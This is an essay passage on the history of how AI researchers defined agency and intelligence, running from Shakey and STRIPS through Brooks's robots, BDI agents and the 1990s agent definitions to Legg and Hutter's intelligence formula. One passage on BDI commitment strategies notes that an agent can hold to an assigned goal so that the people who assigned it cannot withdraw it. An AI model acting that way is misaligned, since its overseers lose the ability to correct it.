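Kuipers and colleagues describe a "chasm" between a planner that only has to print its plan and a robot that has to carry one out in a world where things often go wrong. SRI worked on its robot, Shakey, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers, and it communicated by radio with a computer far too big for it to carry.

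*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints a description of the system's five levels. The lowest was the vehicle and its radio links. The second consisted of simple commands such as "roll" and "tilt", and the third of ready-made skills such as pushing an object. At the fourth level, STRIPS combined the skills into plans, and at the fifth, a program called PLANEX supervised their execution.

Shakey's routine for going through a door shows how the robot combined perception with action. The routine was a list of conditions, each paired with an action. The computer carried out the action for the first condition that was true, then started again at the top. If Shakey was directly in front of an open door, it drove through. If it was near an open door but not lined up with it, it lined itself up. If it was near a door and had no information on whether the door was open, it took a picture. If the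 door was closed, the routine reported failure, and in any other case Shakey drove to a spot near the door. The programmers did not need a special instruction for missing the doorway, because Shakey would try again on the next pass through the list.

PLANEX dealt with failures of the plan as a whole. After every action it checked the conditions for the remaining steps, starting from the goal and working backwards. For the box-fetching plan, the checks were roughly these:

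| Condition, checked from the top | What Shakey does |
|---|---|
| The box is in room 1 | Stops |
| Shakey is with the box in a room next to room 1 | Pushes the box into room 1 |
| Shakey is next door to such a room, and the box is in it | Goes through the door to the box |
| None of these | Waits for a new plan from STRIPS |

If a colleague carried the box into room 1 while Shakey was on its way, Shakey would stop because there was nothing left to do. If a push failed, it would push again. If someone moved the box to room 3, none of the conditions would hold, because no door connects rooms 3 and 1, and STRIPS would have to make a new plan. PLANEX checked its list of statements, not the room, so it could respond to what had happened only if the camera or another sensor detected it. Fikes and colleagues also describe a case in which Shakey finds a locked door between the second and third rooms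 of its route. PLANEX may then be able to reuse an earlier step of the plan to go round through a fourth room. Making a new plan after every action would have been simpler, but Fikes and colleagues thought it would take too much computation, which is understandable when a plan could take fourteen minutes.

Shakey operated in seven rooms with eight doors and a few boxes, which STRIPS used about 160 statements to describe. Nilsson's report describes how the team made the rooms easier for Shakey to see. The boxes and wedges were plain red, grey or white. The team had first used black for contrast, but black surfaces reflected too little light for the range-finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings and put a dark moulding at the foot of the walls, which Shakey also used to correct its estimate of where it was. Shakey had no arm, so the actions for opening and closing doors in the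 STRIPS experiments existed only in software.

Even there, Shakey was slow. Moravec (1998) writes in *ROBOT* that on "a very good day" it could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the account by Kuipers and colleagues, thinks it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total. Three robots at Carnegie Mellon University, which Feigenbaum counts among Shakey's descendants, had together covered 1,000 kilometres by November 2014.

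Shakey nevertheless did most of what the coding agent in the introduction does, but only for a narrow range of tasks. This is evidence that a loop of acting and checking does not produce general intelligence on its own. However, the computers of 1970 were so weak that Shakey is limited evidence of what the loop might contribute to a better system.

### "General intelligent action"

Drawing on two decades of such programs, Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). A physical symbol system is a machine that can hold, create, copy and change patterns that can stand for things, such as "box 1 is in room 2" in STRIPS. Any ordinary computer qualifies. "Sufficient" means that such a machine could show general intelligence if it had enough capacity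 and the right program. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, is such a system.

Newell and Simon defined "general intelligent action" as behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, over about the range that people can manage. A system without ends could not meet this definition, however much it knew. Their definition therefore included something close to the constitutive claim, that nothing without agency counts as generally intelligent, which their experiments did not test.

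Their definition requires little agency, however. Someone else may assign the system's ends, and its environment may be very limited. The Logic Theorist, which belonged to the tradition they were defending, only printed proofs. If printing a proof counts as an action, a system that only answers questions could probably satisfy their definition too, provided we accept that answering correctly is one of its ends.

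### The knowledge level

Newell gave goals a more exact role in his paper "The Knowledge Level" (1982). Engineers can describe a computer by its voltages, by its logic circuits or by the symbols in its program. Newell added a level above the program that describes a system only by what it knows, what its goals are and which actions it can take. These are connected by a single law, the principle of rationality, which states that an agent will choose an action if it knows that the action will bring about one of its goals.

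A visitor to SRI could have used this principle to predict Shakey's behavior without reading its code. If she knew that Shakey's goal was to have the box in room 1 and that its information placed the box in room 2, she could predict that it would head for room 2. If it went to room 3 instead, she would have to revise her view of its information or its goal, and she could not tell which from that one observation.

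The principle also makes wrong predictions, as Newell recognised. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so the principle predicts that a program that knows the rules will play perfectly. No program can do the necessary computation in the time available. The Logic Theorist had the axioms from which theorem 2.12 follows, but still failed to prove it without help. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell used this gap to define intelligence. A system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates the behaviour the knowledge level predicts, which means using all that it knows for its goals. This definition separates intelligence from knowledge, since a system that knows little can still make perfect use of what it knows. But the definition requires goals, because the principle of rationality cannot predict behaviour without them.

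### When a machine has a goal

Newell's principle applies only to systems that have goals, so using it requires knowing when a machine can justifiably be said to have them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had offered an answer in "Intentional Systems" (1971), which distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its circuits. From the design stance, one assumes that its parts or program will do what they were designed to do. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and asks what would be rational for it to do. Someone playing against a good program has time only for the intentional stance. She expects it to take her undefended queen because that would help it win.

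In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts a good deal of its behaviour. He did not want this to include things like a lectern, because we can predict that it will stay where it is just as well without supposing that it wants to. This is also a reason to exclude the compass and the lake, which caused trouble in Taylor's argument with Rosenblueth and Wiener, since we lose nothing by describing them by their physics alone.

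In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), John McCarthy credited a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He considered such a description legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For a thermostat the description is legitimate but hardly needed, since anyone can understand the device without it. McCarthy chose the thermostat because it is simple enough to show exactly what ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine implies. If the sensor jams at a low reading, for instance, the thermostat "believes" that a hot room is too cold and keeps the heating on.

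McCarthy tied each belief to a particular state inside the device, but Dennett did not require this. He cited a chess programmer's remark that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of that program contained such an instruction. STRIPS clearly has a goal on either view, since the goal is a formula in its memory and an observer can use it to predict what the robot will do.

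One objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer. An engineer who can predict a chess program from its code does not need the intentional stance, but a neighbour who can't does. It would be strange if whether the program had a goal depended on which of them was watching. Dennett considered an extreme version, in which Martians could predict human beings from physics alone. If goals exist only where somebody needs them for prediction, humans would have none as far as the Martians were concerned.

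Dennett's fullest reply came in "Real Patterns" (1991). He argued that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If Shakey made fifty runs, with the doors and boxes arranged differently each time, the lists of its wheel movements would have little in common. Yet "it gets a box into room 1" would correctly describe the outcome of most runs. The engineer could predict every turn of the wheels on every run and still miss this pattern, but she could discover it by asking what Shakey would have done if a door had been locked.

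This is a good answer to the worry that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it does not guarantee that a system has exactly one correct set of goals. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact to show which was right. Observers must also choose how many exceptions to tolerate in exchange for a simpler description. Dennett left this choice to informal judgement, which researchers have since tried to replace with mathematics.

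### Goals from outside and a world described in advance

People supplied every final goal in these programs. The experimenters gave the Logic Theorist a theorem to prove, and Shakey's operators typed in a statement for the robot to make true. The 1966 aims of the Shakey project, which Nilsson reprints, included the creation of "intermediate strategies and goals", and the robot did create subgoals such as getting into room 2. But once the box was in room 1, PLANEX stopped and Shakey did nothing until somebody gave it another task. In this respect it had less agency than the tortoise Elsie, which changed what it was heading for when its battery ran low. Choosing its own tasks would not have improved Shakey's means-ends analysis, so planning for a goal and forming one seem to be separate abilities.

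The programs also needed people to describe the world for them beforehand. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had identified part of this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. If we tell a computer, in logic, that pushing a box through a door changes where the box is, it cannot infer from this that the doors still connect the same rooms or that the other boxes have stayed where they were. We would need to add statements about everything the push does not change. For the STRIPS experiments, with ten operators and roughly 160 statements, that could mean up to 1,600 additions, nearly all so obvious that a person would not think to state them.

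STRIPS avoided this by assuming that a statement remains true unless the action's delete list removes it. This takes little computation, but it works only if the designers have foreseen every effect. Suppose there is a lamp on the box. When Shakey pushes the box into room 1, STRIPS updates the box's location but still lists the lamp as being in room 2. The designers could add a rule for things on top of boxes, but they would then need another for a lamp whose cable is plugged into the wall. STRIPS also assumed that actions were instantaneous, that only one happened at a time and that nothing changed unless the robot changed it, which is false if a person walks through the room.

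Logicians later found compact ways to state what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers have been more interested in the broader problem of how a system can tell which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. Dennett illustrated it in "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon and explodes. Its designers build a second robot that checks the side effects of its plans, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, and the bomb goes off before it acts.

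A slow robot in an unchanging room can use a description of the room that someone has prepared. In other settings, the description must be accurate and ready in time to be useful. Lassiter and Bent report that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings considered this a problem for all agents that reason from symbolic descriptions. They also raised the problem of representing complicated processes in symbols at all. Newell and Simon could reply that the programs of their day had too few symbols and too little knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would soon argue that a robot could manage better without any such description of the world.

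## 1985–1997: Robots without plans, agents with intentions, and the textbook definitions

Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that the designers of robots like Shakey had divided the work in the wrong way. In their robots, information passed from the sensors to a model of the world, then to a planner and finally to the motors, so the robot could do nothing until every stage worked. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. He first built a complete control system that only avoided obstacles. Once it worked, he left it unchanged and added a second layer that made the robot wander, then a third that made it explore. He called this a subsumption architecture because each new layer can take over, or subsume, the role of the layers below it.

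### One robot, three layers

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and carried a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes. Each layer of its control system consisted of small programs, or modules, that ran at the same time and sent one another short messages over "wires". The modules shared no memory and had no central controller.

The bottom layer kept Allen from touching things. One module used the echoes to map nearby obstacles. Another treated each obstacle as pushing the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the total force was large enough, a third module sent a command to turn and drive in its direction. A separate module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.

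Suppose Allen stands in a corridor, one metre from the left wall and two metres from the right. The simulated push from the left wall is four times as strong, so Allen moves right until the two pushes nearly cancel, around the middle. If someone shoves it towards a wall, it moves back, although nothing in the program refers to the middle of the corridor.

In the second layer, a module called Wander picked a random heading about every ten seconds. Another module, Avoid, combined this heading with the pushes from the bottom layer, so that Allen went roughly the chosen way but curved around obstacles. Avoid sent its commands to the same input as the bottom layer's steering commands, and for a set time after each message from Avoid, its commands replaced the bottom layer's. Brooks calls this suppression. The bottom layer received no signal that this had happened and kept calculating pushes. Its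 emergency stop still worked because nothing suppressed it. If Avoid stopped sending messages, the bottom layer took over the steering again.

The third layer became active when Allen had been idle for a few seconds. It blocked the wandering and searched for a long stretch of free space. Brooks had intended to use cameras for this, but the vision program was not ready, so he used the sonars. A planning module then received an angle and a distance and sent headings to Avoid, where they suppressed the random ones from Wander. The module stopped when wheel measurements indicated that Allen had arrived.

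With only the bottom layer running, Allen found an empty space and stayed there until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With all three layers, it usually set off for the farthest point in the room and went around people who stepped in front of it. Sometimes a false echo gave it a target on the far side of a wall. Allen then drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the target and the push of the wall balanced. After Allen had been idle for a few seconds, the third layer looked for a new target. Allen could therefore recover from an impossible plan without representing what had gone wrong. The trials lasted only a few hours, and Brooks's 1986 paper reports that the people who served as moving obstacles took care to move slowly.

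Allen had the goal of keeping clear space around it, in the broad sense of "goal" that also covers thermostats, although no module stored that goal. The planning module in its third layer, however, did store a target. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his work, Brooks later wrote that he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine, though he allowed partial models of the world. Allen's third layer fits rather badly with his rejection of explicit goals.

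A later robot, Herbert, fits it better. Herbert wandered around the laboratory's offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks, though its behaviour modules sent one another no messages. A laser-based can finder drove the robot until its arm faced a can, but did not signal the arm. The arm began to search when its own modules detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can there, Herbert took it and pulled back its arm as if it had found the can itself. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, attributes such "seemingly goal-directed behavior" to the interaction of simpler behaviours that have no goal. An observer could predict much of what Herbert did by assuming that it wanted cans, but the hand would presumably have closed on a pencil too, and the assumption would not have predicted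 that.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Brooks generalized from these robots to his "physical grounding hypothesis", which states that building an intelligent system requires grounding its representations in the physical world through sensors and actuators. Typed input and output do not meet this requirement, which rules out the machine in Turing's test. The hypothesis is a strong version of the construction claim, that building general intelligence requires agency.

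Brooks's practical argument is that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses the right things often enough does not need a list of everything an action leaves unchanged, so it avoids much of the frame problem. His other argument comes from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but humans in roughly their present form are only 2.5 million years old, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks infers that moving about and reacting are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move and react.

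One could equally infer that symbols were the key invention, since progress became so fast once they existed. Brooks answers that robots built around symbols perform worse than his own. That is a fair answer for building robots, but it does not show that a system without a body needs the same foundation. This question became pressing later, with the arrival of language models.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) concedes that surprisingly many activities need little thought. In a jigsaw puzzle, placing one piece correctly never stops another from fitting, so a player can rely on looking and trying. But he identifies five kinds of activity for which looking is not enough: predicting what other people will do, preparing for things that are out of sight, using advice or a recipe given from someone else's point of view, solving problems such as how much paper a parcel needs, and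 creative activity, including much of language.

His example of making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only the kind of control that Herbert had. But the host must also work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits the guests need, and arrange them on the tray so that they reach the parlour intact. The host can't see from the kitchen how many people are sitting in another room. Herbert could collect cans one at a time because it never mattered how many it would need later.

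Brooks thought it unfair to demand everything at once. Nobody complains that a medical program cannot climb mountains, he wrote, and an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it does not play chess. He also had some evidence that his methods could go further. His group's robot Toto built a map by assigning a small set of modules to each landmark it found and linking the modules of neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activation spread from that landmark through the links and guided Toto there. Toto could therefore head for a place it could not currently sense, which Kirsh thought reactive robots would struggle to do. But it relied on a map and a destination set by a person, which makes it more like the planners Brooks opposed. Brooks also listed coordinating more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

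Many engineers combined the two approaches. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) describe Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA, as combining subsumption with deliberative planning, with 30 modules in six layers.

In another reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agrees that researchers should study complete agents in real surroundings but argues that the surroundings need not be physical. He proposes operating systems and databases as environments. An agent there can sense which files exist and act by changing them, and experiments cost far less than with robots. Today's coding agents work in this kind of environment. If Etzioni is right, intelligence may require acting in an environment even if it doesn't require a body.

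### Beliefs, desires and intentions

While Brooks was removing goals and plans from his robots, other researchers were giving them a more elaborate role. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. A woman may want both to see a film tonight and to finish a report. Once she intends to see the film, she stops comparing the two, looks up the time and turns down a dinner that would clash. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe Bratman's intentions as partial plans that an agent has committed to carrying out. They also separate what an agent intends from what it expects. For example, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain that it will hurt, without intending the pain.

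"BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, define these as parts of a computer system, using air traffic control as their example. Beliefs are the system's information about the likely state of the world, and might be just a database. Desires are the objectives people have given it, such as landing particular flights at particular times. These can conflict. Intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

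Rao and Georgeff argue that a system needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires because the wind can change while it is calculating the best action, and again while the aircraft are following its instructions. If it recalculates after every change, it may spend its time calculating rather than directing aircraft. If it always finishes what it has started, as an ordinary program does, it may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing the chosen plan as an intention lets it continue until something important changes. This assumes that the system can recognise an important change at once, which is close to the problem that Dennett's robot with the bomb on its wagon failed to solve.

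A BDI agent repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs with whatever its sensors have reported.
2. It generates options, meaning plans that would serve its desires if its beliefs are correct.
3. It commits to one or more of these, which become its intentions.
4. It carries out the next step.
5. It reconsiders, dropping intentions that it has achieved or has reason to abandon.

Suppose the system wants to land flight QF001 at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01. At 18:40 it believes the wind is light. It considers a direct route and a longer one for QF001, commits to the direct route and instructs the pilot. At 18:50 another aircraft reports a strong headwind, so QF001 cannot arrive before 19:04. What the system does next depends on which of three commitment strategies distinguished by Rao and Georgeff it follows. The table compares them in this case and in a second one, where the headwind never comes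 but the human controllers want to give the 19:00 slot to an air ambulance.

| Commitment | Keeps the intention until | 19:00 becomes impossible | 19:00 is possible but no longer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Holds the runway for QF001 and tells the pilot to hurry | Holds the runway for QF001 |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed | Lands QF003 at 19:01 and QF001 at 19:04 | Holds the runway for QF001 |
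| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Lands QF003 at 19:01 and QF001 at 19:04 | Gives the runway to the ambulance |

The blind agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitment, so it has to reject the wind report. The open-minded agent gives up in the first case as well as the second because, in Rao and Georgeff's theory, an agent cannot have a goal it believes is unachievable. Rao and Georgeff do not claim that any one strategy is always right, and an agent that changed its plans whenever someone's wishes shifted would exasperate pilots. The second case shows that an agent can pursue an assigned goal in a way that stops the people who assigned it from withdrawing it.

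Rao and Georgeff had a system of this kind, OASIS, on trial at Sydney airport. They argued that beliefs, desires and intentions are all necessary in settings that change about as fast as the system can calculate. Allen's surroundings were arguably such a setting, and the stored target in its third layer worked much like an intention. Allen kept the target while other layers steered it around people, and dropped it on arriving or after sitting idle. The two schools seem to have differed more in the terms they used than in the machines they built, at least when a robot had to go somewhere.

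### Three definitions from 1995 and 1996

By the mid-1990s the word "agent" covered Allen, OASIS and a great deal of other software. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around it. They defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A rational agent is one that does whatever it should expect to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and what it knows. They also distinguished several types of agent, which a vacuuming robot can illustrate:

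| Type | What it uses to choose an action | How it vacuums |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | The current reading only | Sucks when it detects dirt, turns when it hits something |
| Model-based | A record of parts of the world it cannot sense now | Remembers where it has been and goes to the areas it has missed |
| Goal-based | A description of the state to bring about | Plans a route that leaves the kitchen clean and ends at the charger |
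| Utility-based | A number for how good each outcome would be | Weighs clean floors against battery use and noise |
| Learning | Any of these methods, which it improves with experience | Finds out that the kitchen is dirtiest after breakfast and starts there |

The difference between goals and utilities matters when a robot cannot do everything it is meant to do. Suppose its battery will last for one more room. A clean kitchen is worth 8 points, and the robot has a 50 percent chance of finishing it. A clean hall is worth 5 points, and the chance is 90 percent. The expected values are 4 and 4.5, so a utility-based robot cleans the hall. A goal-based robot whose goal is "both rooms clean" has no basis for choosing, because neither option achieves that goal.

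Only the third type and those built on it store a goal. Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent does not require one, since the performance measure can exist only in the designer's mind. They meant the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In later editions they remarked that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. If a calculator is an agent, the claim that general intelligence requires agency is true but almost trivial.

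Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set stricter requirements in a 1995 survey. Their weak notion of agency requires four properties: autonomy (working without direct intervention), social ability (communicating with people or other agents), reactivity (responding in good time to changes) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal). Their strong notion also requires that the system have states we normally attribute to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, or that its designers describe it in those terms. Herbert fits at most the weak notion, while a BDI agent fits the strong one because its designers build it from components named after such states.

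In "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a test to separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and keeps sensing it and acting on it. Its actions must serve an agenda of its own, and they must influence what it will sense later. A payroll program might be said to sense and act, since it takes in hours and prints out wages. But it fails the test because it runs once and stops, and because the wages it prints do not normally affect what it receives next. A spelling checker run on a finished letter fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might pass.

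The three definitions disagree about even the simplest of the test systems from the introduction:

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent, of the simple reflex type | Agent, usually utility-based, since it scores the positions it foresees |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | Fails, as it takes no initiative and communicates with nobody | Doubtful, as it pursues a win but communicates only through its moves |
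| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | Fails, unless McCarthy's three "beliefs" count | Fails on most designs, though opponents may describe it as wanting to win |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent, since its heating changes its next reading | Agent during a game, since its moves shape the positions it meets |

Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent, so an "agenda of its own" can be one that a designer built in. Franklin kept this usage in his 2020 paper with Kugele. Whether the chess program passes Franklin and Graesser's test also depends on how people use it. It is an agent during a game, but when the same code is given a single position from a newspaper puzzle and prints the winning move, it is no more an agent than the payroll program. Similarly, the question-only language model fails the test when it answers one question and stops, but in a long conversation its answers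 influence what it reads next. By this test, agency belongs to a program and its surroundings together, which fits the view that one should look for it in the scaffold as well as in the network.

### The definitions thirty years later

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that it has. Her evidence includes two papers from one leading AI conference. In one, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they are systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Companies also define the term differently. Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide the control flow of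 an application. Researchers can therefore test "agents" on benchmarks built for a different kind of system.

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for agency. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, whether or not someone else set the goals. And it must keep a representation of its environment from one interaction to the next. She excludes basic chatbots, which only turn inputs into outputs. The thermostat also fails these requirements, because it does not plan.

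Bent's second requirement also says that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment rather than being fixed targets for optimisation. A chess program always aims to win, so it seems to fail this requirement however cleverly it plans, and so would OASIS if its controllers never changed their minds. But someone who spends forty years trying to prove one theorem also has a fixed goal. Requiring the plan, but not the goal, to adapt would avoid this problem.

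*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) combines two older definitions of agency. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders required interaction, autonomy and the ability to learn, but no goal. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues required that an agent be distinct from its environment, be able to start an interaction, and act according to some norm or goal. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, a thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't learn, but a learning system with no goal qualifies. The 1943 paper on purpose implies almost the opposite.

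Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that the field has kept only Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, mostly as autonomy and goal-directedness, and that this notion is too thin. A robot may be highly autonomous on an orderly factory floor but not in a crowd, or may navigate alone yet depend on people for its goals, so a single scale of autonomy hides these differences. They propose three criteria. An agent's actions must be based on its own beliefs and desires, they must follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer must be able to explain them by those beliefs and desires. A hungry person who believes the fridge is in the kitchen and turns on the light to get to it meets all three.

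The history is somewhat less one-sided than this suggests. The belief-desire-intention model implements the strong notion of agency, and according to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, it has been the basis of much research on autonomous agents for thirty years. Wilson and colleagues are more convincing about everyday usage, where people often use levels of autonomy as a proxy for agency. Their third criterion is also debatable, because it depends partly on the observer. Engineers can read an air traffic system's reasons from its database but cannot easily do the same with a large neural network. A better way to inspect the network would help them understand it, but it is hard to see why that would make the network more of an agent.

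Bent uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features people associate with agents, without trying to settle what agency is. She places any system that meets her minimum requirements on five dimensions. Lassiter and Bent have since built the Agent Compendium, a public collection of ways to measure each dimension. For a coding agent, environmental interaction would cover how well it understands and changes the files and programs it works with. Learning and adaptation is whether it improves with experience, and autonomy is how long it can continue without guidance. Goal-directed behaviour is its ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. Temporal coherence is whether its memory, context and intentions stay consistent, so that it doesn't undo its own earlier decisions.

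One of the measures Lassiter and Bent collect scores how well a robot finds its way to a destination. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took, and the final score is the average over all runs. A robot that takes the shortest path on two runs, takes a path twice as long on a third and fails a fourth scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63. This is a sensible measure of the robot's skill but a poor measure of its agency, because a robot that searches every corridor for an hour without finding the right door scores 0, the same as one that never moves.

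## From 2000: Intelligence defined as success at reaching goals

The definitions of the 1990s separate agents from other programs but do not rank agents by intelligence. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. He and Shane Legg later developed it into a way to score any agent's intelligence.

Legg also suggested the name "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. They thought "Real AI" was too controversial, and "strong AI" implied that existing programs were weak. Goertzel asked his friends for ideas and took Legg's. He learned years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. According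 to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among computer scientists frustrated with the direction of their field.

The term "artificial general intelligence" did not specify whether a machine must pursue goals. Gubrud used it for systems that could do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, which describes their usefulness rather than their agency. Peter Voss, another early user of the term, required that a system acquire knowledge autonomously and direct its own learning.

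### One sentence from seventy definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and looked for recurring features. They found that intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, concerns the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed these features into one sentence, in which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

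Ten of the collection's 18 definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, including Newell and Simon's and Legg and Hutter's own, but none of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies uses the word "goal". The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which a person can do without acting on their surroundings.

In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reply that reasoning, planning and abstract thinking help an agent to reach goals, so their definition covers these abilities without listing them. They also concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they object that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. This is a good reason to include goals in a measure of intelligence, but a weaker reason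 to include them in the concept, because an agent can have an ability that nobody can observe at the time, as a chess champion does while she sleeps.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into an equation, in which Υ is the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The measure is the sum of the agent's expected success in each environment, with simpler environments given more weight.

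The agent is its policy, π. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and the policy gives the probability of each possible action based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter let anything produce the actions, including a human pushing buttons on a keyboard or a program that prints the digits of the square root of *e* regardless of what it observes.

The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward based on the same history. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

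V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for policy π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V is between 0 and 1. The environment determines what earns reward, so the goal is not a separate term. A chess environment, for instance, might give a reward for winning.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the definition also needs a fixed "reference machine" to run the programs.

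The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ). Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. A test that gave the two formulas equal weight would not favour people who answer 10.

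Finally, Σ adds up the results for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, of which there are infinitely many. A single environment can reward stupidity. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. The player gets each note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who gives that answer on that round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive. Such cases have little effect on Υ because environments that follow the simpler pattern carry more weight.

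### Three environments

An invented example with only three environments, of complexity 2, 3 and 5, shows how the weights work. The last column shows the sum of each agent's expected rewards, each multiplied by the weight above it.

| | Complexity 2 | Complexity 3 | Complexity 5 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.03125 | |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.238 |
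| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.028 |

The specialist in the simplest environment beats the generalist because that environment has more weight than the other two combined. It wins even though it does badly in one of the others and fails completely in the third. The "wide range" in Legg and Hutter's sentence therefore refers to total weight, not to how many kinds of environment an agent can handle.

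With infinitely many environments, a specialist usually does worse than this. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess carries little weight, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. That ranking seems right for a measure of generality.

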